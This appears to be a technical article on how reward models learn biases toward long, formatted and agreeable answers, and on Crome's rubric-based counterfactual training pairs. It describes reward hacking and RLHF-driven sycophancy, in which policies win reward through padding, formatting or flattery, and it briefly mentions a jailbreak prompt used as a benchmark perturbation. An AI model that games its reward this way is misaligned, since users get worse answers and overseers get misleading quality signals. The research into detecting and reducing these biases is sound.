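# Using rubric-based synthetic data to remove length, formatting and tone biases from reward models

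## How reward models come to favour length, formatting and tone

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for how good the answer is. Developers use reward models to train language models for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy or tact, which nobody can write down as a program. They collect comparisons in which a person or another language model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and they fit the reward model to those choices. They then use its scores to train or steer the policy, the language model that people end up talking to. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

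A reward model's score is a proxy for quality, and where the two differ, the policy can earn reward without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. Reward models often give extra credit to answers that are long, heavily formatted or agreeable. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) introduced a remedy called Crome, which adds training pairs that a language model writes from a list of quality criteria. The need for these extra pairs comes from how reward models learn to score answers from ordinary comparisons.

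### From comparisons to scores

The usual recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The model assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters: equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training usually starts from a language model that already follows instructions, and adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If y⁺ is the answer that won and y⁻ the one that lost, the loss on that pair is

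−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is close to zero when the winner already scores far above the loser, and large when the ranking is confidently wrong.

Quality appears nowhere in this formula. Any property that helps to predict the winner lowers the loss, whatever the reason it does so. Suppose that every pair sets a long answer against a short one, that the long one wins 65% of the time, and that length is the only thing the reward model can detect. A long answer then scores w and a short one scores 0, and the average loss is −0.65 log σ(w) − 0.35 log(1 − σ(w)). That is smallest where σ(w) = 0.65, which gives

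w = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62.

The fitted weight describes the data correctly, but it also means that padding a short answer with sentences that add nothing raises its score by 0.62. The weight would be the same whether the long answers in the data won because they were longer or, as may be the case, because they explained more.

Real reward models detect many properties besides length. If a reward model could measure completeness well, and that was what the annotators cared about, its weight on length would shrink towards zero. But completeness is hard to measure and length is easy, so the model keeps some weight on length. Papers on Crome and related methods use "causal attribute" for a property that determines how good an answer is for its prompt, such as accuracy. A spurious attribute is correlated with winning answers in the data but doesn't make them better.

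### From scores to a policy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out what happens next in a form that covers most training methods. The developer looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the policy before this stage and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved away from it. The number β sets how hard the training pushes. The ideal solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(β r(x, y)) and rescales. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, approximates this.

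In the worked example, annotators preferred the long answer in roughly two pairs out of three. If the starting policy writes long answers half the time, the formula gives a share of 65% after optimisation at β = 1 and about 96% at β = 5. At β = 5, optimisation has therefore made the policy favour long answers much more strongly than the annotators did.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. With N = 8 and the same policy, which writes long answers half the time, at least one of the eight is long 99.6% of the time. If the answers would otherwise score the same, a long one wins whenever there is one, even if the bias adds only a hundredth of a point.

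Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preferred and rejected answers, without a reinforcement-learning loop. A reward model often labels those answers beforehand, so the labels reflect whatever it favours. In *From Lists to Emojis*, for instance, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) sampled five answers per prompt, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and trained on those pairs.

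Shapira and his co-authors also found that light optimisation makes a yes-or-no behaviour such as flattery more common if the starting policy's answers that show it score higher on average than those that do not. The size of the shift depends on how mixed the starting policy's answers are, so a policy that never flatters has no flattery to amplify. Under heavier optimisation, the average matters less because rare answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of the shift.

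### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave the first thorough account of the length problem in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three preference datasets and ran PPO against each model. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human-labelled answers, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To separate out the effect of length, they sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher rewards within bands; the rest came from answers moving into longer bands. The within-band share was 27% on a synthetic dialogue dataset and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

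They then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the untuned one in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour long answers. But that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight samples gave even longer answers and won only 48%.

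More recent measurements show that length bias depends heavily on the model. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. FsfairX, an open reward model from 2024, ranked the pair correctly 95.1% of the time when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. The two groups contain different questions, and one may be harder, which could account for some of the gap. But GRM, a smaller reward model, scored 89.9% and 89.3% on the same groups, so difficulty probably does not explain most of it. GRM's results also show that a reward model need not have this kind of length bias, and some newer models even penalise verbosity.

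### Formatting

Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a pattern such as bold text, lists or emojis, removed the pattern, and compared the scores of the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each pattern. An unbiased reward model should score the version with the pattern higher about 50% of the time. FsfairX did so 95.5% of the time for bold text, 68.5% for lists and 15% for emojis, so it penalised emojis.

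In a second experiment, the researchers traced such preferences to the training data. They first removed every pair that contained the pattern under study, and a reward model trained on the remaining pairs favoured lists 51% of the time, which is about chance. When they added pairs in which the version with a list won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. Adding the same proportion of pairs that favoured bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Policies trained with DPO on labels from these reward models used more bold text and more lists than the model they started from.

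*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer measurement on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers to the same prompts in different styles. Holding the prompts fixed makes this a cleaner comparison than splitting RewardBench by length.

| Reward model | Correct answer better formatted | Same formatting | Wrong answer better formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
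| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |

When the formatting favours the wrong answer, the Tulu reward model picks that answer about two-thirds of the time (chance would be 50%).

In one of Shinoda and colleagues' examples, two answers explain why leaves change colour in autumn. The wrong answer is long, puts key phrases in bold and attributes the change to a made-up "autumn hormone". The correct answer says in two plain sentences that chlorophyll fades and other pigments show through. FsfairX scored the wrong answer at −3.0312 and the correct one at −3.0468. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the wrong answer has a 50.4% chance of winning, which is practically a tie, but best-of-N would still return it because its score is higher.

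### Tone

Tone covers politeness, praise for the user, and agreement with what the user already believes, which need not occur together. The evidence is strongest for agreement. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the right answer. They then rewrote the prompt so that the user suggested a wrong answer, and counted how often the reward model preferred the suggested answer. The rate ranged from 24% to 63% across five reward models. The highest rate came from an old model, but one of the newer ones reached 58%. The questions had checkable answers, and the reward models had already scored the right ones highest, so uncertainty about the facts is a weak explanation.

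Politeness has a smaller effect. When Sun and colleagues added minor politeness markers to the rejected answers in a test set, the Skywork reward model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%.

The evidence that reward models favour flattery is more mixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them flattering ("You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!") and compared the choices of reward models with those of human volunteers. The volunteers chose the flattering version about half the time, and the four reward models chose it no more often than they did. General-purpose language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose it about 75–85% of the time. Developers often use such judges to label preference data, and a reward model trained on those labels would presumably learn the same preference.

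### Why the data carry these correlations

The preference data used to train reward models are already skewed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the winners in preference datasets. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer won 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time, so the 65% in the worked example is only slightly above the top of this range. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer had list-like structure, that answer won 65.5% of the time.

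Reward models have some good reasons to favour length and structure. A longer answer often contains more information, and Singhal and colleagues say that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise for. When Bharadwaj and colleagues showed volunteers pairs that differed mainly in whether the text was a list, the reward models' preferences differed from those of the human majority only about 15% of the time, the lowest rate of the five features they studied. A reward model that gave lists no credit would be wrong about what people like. The label "spurious" is hard to apply because the value of a feature depends on the request. Extra length may suit a request for a tutorial but be useless in reply to a yes-or-no question, and pooled data don't separate these cases.

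A reward model's biases also depend on who labels the data and what they are asked to judge. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured emojis and links, while human annotators did not, and that it generally preferred long answers, bold text and lists more strongly than they did. Format preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking about specific qualities first reduces the influence of presentation on the verdict. If raters reward answers that affirm their views, a reward model that fits the ratings accurately will reward such answers too.

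Training can then exaggerate patterns in the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how strongly their five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness) correlated with preferences on controlled pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for human choices, a slight dislike, and +0.36 for reward models. Singhal and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They followed individual training pairs over several passes through the data and found that the reward model learned little about most of them. The minority on which it became confident were mostly pairs where the longer answer won, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer won. Reward models therefore seem to learn length first when the rest of the signal is weak.

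### Testing whether a ranking holds

A reward model can strongly favour bold text or lists and still score high on RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues found that few of the benchmark's pairs have either feature in only one answer, so this bias barely lowers the score.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *reWordBench*, from the same items. They altered the prompts and answers in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, and measured how far accuracy dropped. Some alterations follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate the noise of ordinary use, such as paraphrases, typing errors, and translation into Spanish and back. The rest are specific to particular subjects, such as shortening variable names in Python code or putting a known jailbreak prompt before a harmful request.

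In RewardBench's mathematics items, every correct solution puts its final result in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one puts it under a heading that reads "Answer", so a reward model can identify the correct solution from the format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the mathematics unchanged, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%.

However, most of the 28 alterations in reWordBench change both answers in the same way. A reward model that adds points for length could keep its rankings through nearly all of them, so a good result on the benchmark is evidence that the model is stable under rewording, but only weak evidence that it no longer rewards padding.

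## How the rubric decides what counts as quality

A reward model can learn to ignore length or formatting only if its training data separate those features from quality, which requires defining quality. In Crome, a language model defines it by writing five criteria for each prompt. These criteria stand in for the causal attributes in an idealised model of what determines an answer's reward.

### The causal model

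*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* splits the properties of an answer A to a prompt Q into causal attributes C(A), such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious attributes SP(A), such as length and formatting. The true reward R* depends only on the prompt and the causal attributes:

R*(Q, A) = f*(Q, C(A)).

R* therefore does not depend on SP(A) when the prompt and causal attributes are fixed. If someone already knew exactly how accurate, relevant and complete an answer was, they would learn nothing more about its quality by counting the words.

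Length and quality can still be correlated. A careful writer may both check facts and write at length, which makes long answers better on average. The two kinds of attribute can also affect each other directly, since a fuller explanation takes more words. The causal model allows both and requires only that two answers to the same prompt have the same true reward if they match on every causal attribute.

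Crome also assumes that the relationship between causal attributes and reward would stay the same if different annotators had labelled the data or a different language model had written the answers. Correlations between spurious attributes and reward could change under those conditions. Emojis fit this description of a spurious attribute because GPT-4 favoured them when it labelled preference data and human annotators did not.

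The assumption that f* is stable across annotators is a strong one, and the developers do not test it. Annotators disagree about substance as well as style. One may forgive a missing caveat in a short answer while another marks it down, so f* differs between them even though both are judging completeness and conciseness. A shared bias creates the opposite problem. If every annotator gives extra credit for length, that preference stays the same when the annotator changes, so it looks causal.

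### Why the spurious attributes can stay unlisted

Crome changes only an answer's causal attributes, such as accuracy, so it doesn't require a list of every surface feature that a reward model might exploit, which nobody could write. If two versions of an answer differ only in accuracy, then length, tone and layout can't explain why one is preferred. The same is true of features nobody thought of as a risk, such as emojis.

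The June 2025 preprint of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* turned this intuition into a theorem. In its idealised setting, every attribute is either present or absent, and the true reward is a sum of a few terms, each a causal attribute or a product of two. The learned reward may also contain spurious attributes and their products with causal ones. Each training pair flips one causal attribute and leaves everything else alone. The weights come from Lasso, a form of regression that limits their total size. With k causal attributes, ℓ spurious attributes and m pairs, the error in the weights is at most roughly

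T × (1/k + √(log(k + ℓ) / m)),

where T is the total size of the true weights outside the largest few.

The number of spurious attributes enters only through a logarithm. With five causal attributes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 raises the logarithm from about 4.7 to 9.2. The square-root term grows by about 41%, and doubling the number of pairs cancels that increase.

If a reward model adds 0.62 for a long answer, both answers in an ideal pair gain 0.62 or neither does, so the bonus cancels and the pair provides no evidence against it. In the theorem, a limit on total weight removes such a bonus. Crome's reward model has no such limit, and it also trains on the original comparisons, where the correlation with length remains. The pairs can still help indirectly by making accuracy easier to detect, which leaves fewer preferences for length to explain.

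The theorem also assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one, but the preprint includes a counterexample in which an answer's length changes with its clarity. Crome therefore adds neutral pairs, which teach the reward model to score two answers equally when neither addresses the prompt.

The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, leaves out the theorem, keeps one remark about the size of the error, and lists formal guarantees as future work. Its abstract is also more cautious, describing Crome as "inspired by" a causal model, where the preprint had "grounded in", and adding that the criteria are causal or that the oracle "deems" them so. The ICLR wording is more accurate because the causal model explains why the method would work with the right criteria but doesn't guarantee that the oracle finds them.

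### From the model to a rubric

The oracle model in the main experiments is Gemini 2.0 Flash. It receives a training prompt and two answers to it, and must name five "mutually exclusive" attributes for rating an answer to that prompt. It also gives each attribute an importance score, with the scores adding up to 1. It is instructed to base the attributes largely on the question.

In a second step, the oracle takes the attributes one at a time and lists five elements that raise or lower each one. A complete rubric thus has five attributes and 25 elements. The oracle will later rewrite answers to make them better or worse on each attribute, and an instruction to make an answer "more accurate" is vague. An element such as a correct account of how greenhouse gases trap heat gives the oracle something specific to add or degrade.

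The appendix of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* follows one example through the whole procedure. A user wants a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Both answers in the training data give a table with greenhouse gas emissions and land use changes. The preferred answer opens with a sentence introducing the table, explains that the gases trap heat, and ends with a note that global warming has many causes. The rejected answer is shorter, leaves out the heat-trapping mechanism, and refers the reader to a "Table 1" that is nowhere to be found. The oracle produced this rubric, shown here with some of its elements in paraphrase:

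| Criterion | Importance | An element that raises it | An element that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | Correct account of how greenhouse gases cause warming | Irrelevant or false details |
| Completeness | 0.25 | Examples of what land use changes do | Missing explanations that assume prior knowledge |
| Clarity | 0.20 | Explicit statement of how each cause leads to warming | Reference to a source the reader cannot see |
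| Format | 0.15 | Table with suitable column headings | None listed |
| Conciseness | 0.10 | Simple, direct vocabulary | Redundant information |

Most of this is sensible, but the criteria overlap. An explanation of how each cause warms the planet counts towards accuracy, completeness and clarity. The stray reference to Table 1 counts against clarity, and its absence counts in favour of format. A rewrite meant to improve only accuracy may therefore improve three criteria. The pair's preference label would still be correct, but the pair would not show how much accuracy alone contributes to quality.

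One of the elements is a poor guide to quality. Under conciseness, the oracle lists "omission of essential details or context" as an improvement. Omitting them shortens an answer, but a training pair built on this element would teach the reward model to score the less informative answer higher.

Completeness has more than twice the weight of conciseness in the importance scores, but these scores do not settle such conflicts because they do not enter the training loss. The oracle produces rewrites for all five criteria, and a pair about conciseness counts as much as a pair about accuracy if both pass the later filtering.

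### Format and conciseness as causes of quality

Crome lists length and formatting as typical spurious attributes, yet its rubric for the global warming example treats format and conciseness as causal. Treating format as causal is reasonable here because the user asked for a table, and in Crome's causal model the prompt determines which attributes are causal. In another of the paper's examples, the user asks for a description of plumbing diagrams in natural language. The rejected answer is a bare list of fixtures, and the paper calls its list format spurious.

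The oracle has to decide whether a stylistic feature makes an answer better or is only a source of bias, which is difficult. In the global-warming rubric, it gives credit under format for a short introductory sentence that acknowledges the question. Elsewhere in the appendix, the developers describe the opening "Sure, I can help you with that" as politeness that a reward model might wrongly favour. The preferred answer about global warming begins with "Sure, here is a table", which is hard to distinguish from that opening.

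The oracle may have taken this element from the winning answer, since it sees the two answers labeled "accepted" and "rejected" when it lists elements. The instructions tell it not to restrict itself to these examples, but several elements match them closely, including the objection to "See Table 1" and the credit for mentioning other causes. If winning answers in the data often have a friendly opening, a rubric written this way can turn that correlation into a quality criterion.

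The appendix lists the criteria that two oracles wrote for ten other prompts. Conciseness appears in three of Gemini's lists and four of the other oracle's. Pairs about conciseness directly reward shorter answers, so if Crome's reward model is less biased towards length, part of the reason may be that it has learned to score shorter answers higher rather than to ignore length.

The oracle's biases could also affect the rubrics. Language models acting as judges tend to favor lists, bold text and flattery more than people do. Nobody has shown that these preferences affect Gemini 2.0 Flash's rubrics, but the procedure has no step that would reliably catch them. The developers mention a review of each rubric for coherence and consistency, but their published verification prompts check the rewrites, not the criteria.

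### How well the rubric holds up

The developers tested whether a different oracle would choose the same criteria. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model also from Google, each write criteria for 50 random prompts from UltraFeedback, their training dataset. On average, the two models shared 3.72 criteria out of five when GPT-5.1 counted the overlap, and 3.52 when Gemini 3 Pro did.

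These counts are probably somewhat too high. For a question about simulating genetic mutations in C#, the published count is five out of five, but only three of Gemini's five criteria have a match. Gemma's "implementation" and "code quality" are both matched to Gemini's "code quality", and Gemma's "completeness" and "relevance" are both matched to Gemini's "relevance". In another example, "conciseness" counts as a match for "clarity". The comparison also covers only the criteria, and two oracles that both write "clarity" may list quite different elements under it.

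Agreement between two language models is weak evidence that they are right, because models with similar training could easily share a mistaken idea of quality. The test also included no human judgement of which criteria mattered.

The choice of oracle affects the result. A reward model trained with Gemma as the oracle scored 85.15% on RewardBench, compared with 87.84% with Gemini and 81.22% for one trained without Crome. Because the oracle writes both the rubrics and the rewrites, it is unclear from these scores which of the two caused the difference between Gemma and Gemini.

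In the most direct test, the developers replaced the criteria written for each prompt with five fixed surface features: emojis, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. Performance on RewardBench fell. The labels on the published chart appear to show the gap between the two versions. If so, the surface rubric scored 4.6 points lower on average, 7.4 lower in safety and 7.1 lower in hard chat, but 0.7 points higher in ordinary chat.

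The content of the rubric therefore matters. But Crome's full lead over the plain reward model is 6.6 points, so if this reading of the chart is right, the surface version still beat the plain model by about two points. Some of Crome's gain may come from other parts of the procedure or from more training data.

The test also changes two things at once, because the surface criteria are both bad and the same for every prompt. Testing a fixed list of good criteria, such as accuracy, relevance and clarity, would have shown whether writing a new rubric for each prompt is worth the effort. The surface criteria may not always be bad, either, since both oracles named fluency as a criterion of quality for a request to translate an Italian sentence into Polish.

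### The case for criteria that depend on the prompt

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) argue against fixed rubrics in *CARMO*. In their example, a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. The reward model has learned to associate bullet points with comprehensive answers, so the policy returns a superficial outline. Criteria written for this request, such as depth of explanation, would expose the problem.

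In CARMO, a language model first writes criteria c₁ to cₙ for the prompt. It may also look at a reference answer, or at both answers if the task is to compare two. A judge then scores an answer y on each criterion, and the total is

S(y) = β₁s₁(y) + … + βₙsₙ(y),

where sⱼ is the score on criterion j and βⱼ its weight. The answer with the higher total wins. Gupta and colleagues also trained smaller models to imitate both steps, and used the resulting preferences as training data for DPO. In CARMO the criteria remain in use whenever the system scores an answer. Crome's criteria shape the training pairs, and the finished reward model works without them.

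Tutorials and yes-or-no questions illustrate the basic argument for prompt-specific criteria. Suppose half the prompts ask for tutorials, where a long answer is worth +1 and a short one −1, and the other half are yes-or-no questions, where the values are reversed. If long and short answers are equally common in both halves, length has no correlation with reward overall, even though it completely determines the reward within each half. A fixed rubric that scores length therefore can't predict the reward in this example, but a rubric that rewards thoroughness in tutorials and brevity in yes-or-no answers predicts it perfectly.

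Gupta and colleagues prove more generally that, for any finite set of criteria, there is some true reward that no weighted sum of the criteria can predict better than a constant. The theorem is correct, but it does not distinguish fixed rubrics from flexible ones, because it applies to both. If a language model writes five criteria for each prompt, the score on the first criterion is still a single function of the prompt and the answer, and so are the other four scores. A fixed rubric could also handle the small example by including the criterion "length suits the request".

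Their other theorem shows that a linear reward model has a smaller error when it uses only relevant criteria than when some of its criteria are spurious. They define a spurious criterion as one that has almost no correlation with the true reward, so the result is nearly true by definition. It describes what happens after a correlation has broken down. While length still correlates with reward in the training data, adding it as a criterion can reduce the error, which is how the bias arises.

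Gupta and colleagues present the theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as proof of what happens in practice. Their practical evidence includes a 2.1% improvement on RewardBench over earlier methods that use a language model as a judge without task-specific training.

Later results suggest that the benefit of a rubric depends on the kind of prompt. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared a language model that judged answers directly with one that first received a rubric. Across their benchmarks, the rubric raised average accuracy from 64.9% to 71.3%. On a test of precise instruction-following, accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%, but on RewardBench's ordinary chat items it fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. When a prompt states exact requirements, most of the rubric can be taken directly from it. The criteria for open-ended chat are harder to guess, and judging by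 the wrong criteria may be less accurate than judging without a rubric.

### Criteria drawn from the difference between two answers

In the main OpenRubrics method, Liu and colleagues give a language model a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers, and ask for criteria that explain the preference. They divide these criteria into hard rules, which are explicit requirements in the prompt, and principles, which are general qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then uses the rubric to judge the two answers. If it picks the rejected answer, they discard the rubric. Finally, they train a smaller model on the remaining rubrics to write criteria from the prompt alone.

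Contrasting answers makes the criteria relevant to real differences between them, but it assumes that the preference labels are correct. For the science and medical questions in OpenRubrics, those labels came from two existing reward models that ranked the answers. If those models favour length, the rubric has to match that preference, and a principle such as "gives a detailed explanation" is enough to do so. The filter keeps that rubric because it reproduces the label. It might well discard a better rubric that favours the short, correct answer, even though that rubric may be more useful for removing bias.

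Rubrics can also include surface features as explicit criteria. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses a prompt to elicit criteria on which the preferred answer does strictly better. The prompt lists format, style and conciseness as possible categories alongside correctness. If the preferred answer happens to be better formatted, a format criterion satisfies the prompt, whether or not the user cared about format.

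Comparing answers can also miss requirements. Both answers about global warming contain a table, so "gives a table" does not distinguish them, and a purely contrastive rubric could leave it out. The rubric would then not penalize a later answer without a table. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) avoids this by deriving the criteria from the instruction alone. Among other conditions, a criterion must follow from the instruction or the type of task, and good answers that differ in substance must all be able to meet it. The requirement for an introductory sentence in Crome's format criterion would probably fail that test, because a good table needs no introduction.

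Crome falls between the two approaches. The oracle receives both answers, but it must list attributes for rating any answer to the question, and its list included the table. The developers report no experiment in which the oracle received only the prompt. Such an experiment would show how much the rubric depends on the accepted and rejected answers, and so how much of the original bias could pass through it.

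Researchers also disagree about how specific a criterion should be. *CDRRM* (2026), another contrastive method, bars criteria from including names, numbers or sentences taken from the answers unless the instruction requires them. A baseline in *SibylSense* (2026) goes further and draws one general rubric from many pairs. *QUBRIC* (2026) instead argues that a criterion should contain every detail the grader needs. A general criterion such as "is accurate" relies on the judge to know the facts, so a confident, well-formatted error can pass. A specific criterion prevents that, but it can copy a mistake from the stronger answer or penalise a good answer that takes another route. Most of Crome's elements are moderately specific, such as one that names the heat-trapping mechanism without explaining the physics.

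### Criteria written by people

Expert-written rubrics don't rely on a language model's idea of quality. Liu and colleagues note that some benchmarks use them, but that they are costly and hard to produce in large numbers. Crome uses about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, and writing a rubric for each would take 10,000 hours at ten minutes per rubric. A single human-written rubric for all prompts would be cheap, but it would have the weaknesses of any fixed list.

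Experts could still check a sample by writing criteria for the 50 prompts on which Crome's developers compared Gemini and Gemma, or by marking which of the oracles' criteria they would reject. At the same ten minutes per prompt, that is about a day's work. It would also address whether format, conciseness or a polite opening appears in the rubric because users want it or because it was common in the winning answers, which agreement between two language models doesn't show.

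## Rewriting answers along one criterion at a time

Once the oracle has written a rubric for a prompt, it rewrites the prompt's two answers. Each rewrite should change the answer on one criterion, such as accuracy, and leave everything else alone. An answer and its rewrite form a causal pair. The rewrite is labeled as better if the oracle was told to improve the answer and as worse if it was told to degrade it. Nobody has to judge which answer is better, so the pairs take little work to make, but a careless rewrite can make the label misleading or wrong.

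### How the oracle makes a pair

For each comparison between two answers, Crome's oracle improves the rejected answer on each of the five criteria, one at a time, and degrades the preferred answer in the same way. This produces ten rewrites per comparison, or about 600,000 for all of UltraFeedback. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* reports a cost of roughly $120 in output tokens from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

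For each rewrite, the oracle receives the prompt, the answer, the name of the criterion and the five elements that raise or lower it. It must identify which of these elements the answer contains and change them enough to make a significant difference. It must then check that no other quality has changed and return the new version with its reasoning.

Using a second prompt, a language model then compares the rewrite with the original and returns "Pass" only if the named criterion has changed significantly and nothing else has. The developers don't name a separate model for this step, so the oracle presumably checks its own rewrites. They also don't report how many rewrites fail.

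The developers then run the remaining pairs through a reward model trained only on the original comparisons. They drop any pair for which that model gives the correct label a probability of 80% or more, which under the Bradley–Terry model means a reward difference of about 1.4 in favor of the correct answer. They do this to focus training on pairs that the original model gets wrong or is unsure about.

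### The rewrites of the global-warming table

The appendix includes all ten rewrites for the user who wanted a table of two causes of global warming, with the length of each rewrite in brackets. The rejected answer has 64 words and the preferred one has 135.

| Criterion | Rejected answer, improved | Preferred answer, degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Explains how the gases trap heat and why dark ground warms (96) | Claims that the gases "make the sky brighter" (123) |
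| Completeness | Adds heat-trapping, an example and a note on other causes (107) | Leaves both descriptions blank (55) |
| Clarity | Adds heat-trapping, a gloss on "albedo" and an example (90) | Cuts heat-trapping and the example (100) |
| Format | Adds an introductory sentence (69) | Turns the table into running text (132) |
| Conciseness | Cuts the column headings (55) | Adds a chatty opening and repetition (218) |

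Nine of the ten rewrites passed verification. The exception was the conciseness improvement, which kept both descriptions word for word and cut only the column headings and the stray reference to "Table 1". This barely tightened the text and damaged the table the user had asked for. The developers give no reason for the verdict, but either fault would justify it. They still use a paraphrased conciseness improvement of the same answer to illustrate causal pairs in the main text.

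The accuracy degradation passed, although its errors are easy to spot. They include the brighter sky, the claim that cleared land warms because it "becomes smoother", and the closing statement that the two causes are "really the same thing". Real wrong answers are often more plausible, like the one that attributed autumn colours to a made-up hormone. If the plain reward model already assigns a high probability to the original being better, the final filter will drop this pair.

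The verification prompt favours crude errors because it requires a criterion to be "noticeably weakened, not subtly reduced". A reward model would learn more about accuracy from an answer with one believable false figure, but that answer could fail the check. Verification tends to remove subtle errors, and the confidence filter removes blatant ones. The remaining pairs lie somewhere in between, but the developers don't describe them.

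The rewrites also fail to isolate their criteria. The improvements to accuracy, completeness and clarity all add a sentence that begins "These gases trap heat in the atmosphere", so three examples meant to teach different criteria are largely the same. All five improvements also remove the reference to "Table 1".

The conciseness degradation has a more serious fault, because the padded answer introduces a factual error. The preferred answer states that land reflects less sunlight after people clear a forest. The padded version keeps that sentence but adds that without trees the sunlight "is reflected back, causing warming", which contradicts it. This pair was meant to teach conciseness, and it passed verification despite the error.

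The labels of all nine pairs are still reasonable because they favor the better answer. But if a rewrite followed the rubric's advice to omit essential details, the label could favor the worse answer, and the confidence filter would not catch the error. If the plain reward model correctly scores the fuller answer higher, it disagrees with the label, so the filter keeps the pair as a supposedly useful hard case.

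### Why an edit only approximates a counterfactual

A counterfactual answer is the answer that would have resulted if one attribute had been different and the circumstances had otherwise been the same. Crome's developers write it as

A(Cⱼ ← c′)(u),

where Cⱼ is the causal attribute, c′ is its new value, and u stands for everything else that shaped the answer, such as the writer's knowledge and habits. Nobody can observe this answer, because the writer produced only one version under those circumstances. The oracle's rewrite is an estimate of it.

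The definition holds u fixed but allows a change in one attribute to affect others. If a clearer explanation needs more words, the counterfactual answer is longer as well as clearer. The rewriting prompt is stricter, since it requires the oracle to preserve every other aspect of the answer. That is sometimes impossible because even a one-word gloss on "albedo" makes the answer longer.

Some off-target changes are therefore inseparable from the intended edit, and even a better rewriter could not avoid them. Others come from the rewriter's own tendencies, such as correcting typos, which a more careful rewriter could suppress.

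Rewriting an answer along one criterion can also change its length. In eight of the nine verified causal pairs about global warming, the winner is the longer answer, by between 3 and 80 words. The shorter answer wins only in the conciseness pair. On average, the winner is 17 words longer, compared with 71 in the original comparison.

One prompt isn't enough to tell how common this is, but it is expected when most of a rubric's criteria reward adding something and only conciseness rewards cutting. Crome relies on its neutral pairs, which are labeled as ties, to counteract these side effects.

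### Cancelling the rewriter's habits

Off-target changes cause the same difficulty when researchers use rewrites to measure a bias. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, wanted to know how much a reward model's score depends on an attribute W, such as positive sentiment. They define the effect as the average of

r(x, answer with W) − r(x, answer without W),

where the two answers differ in nothing but W. An obvious way to estimate it is to have a language model rewrite each answer so that W switches, then compare the rewrite with the original. But GPT-4o, their rewriter, also tidies spelling and layout, and the score reflects that too.

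Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o first removes W from an answer that has it, then puts it back. Reber and colleagues ignore the original and compare the two rewrites:

r(x, rewrite with W restored) − r(x, rewrite without W).

Both texts now have GPT-4o's spelling and layout, so these no longer affect the difference.

A little algebra shows when this works. Suppose that the score is a sum a(W) + b(h), where h covers everything that the rewriter might change by accident. Let h₀ be its value in the original answer, and let b̄ be the average of b(h) after a rewrite. For an answer that has W, the expected differences are

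original − rewrite = a(1) − a(0) + b(h₀) − b̄,

second rewrite − first rewrite = a(1) − a(0) + b̄ − b̄ = a(1) − a(0).

The single rewrite leaves an error of b(h₀) − b̄, which the double rewrite removes. This error is negative if the original was untidier than GPT-4o's writing and the reward model gives untidy text lower scores.

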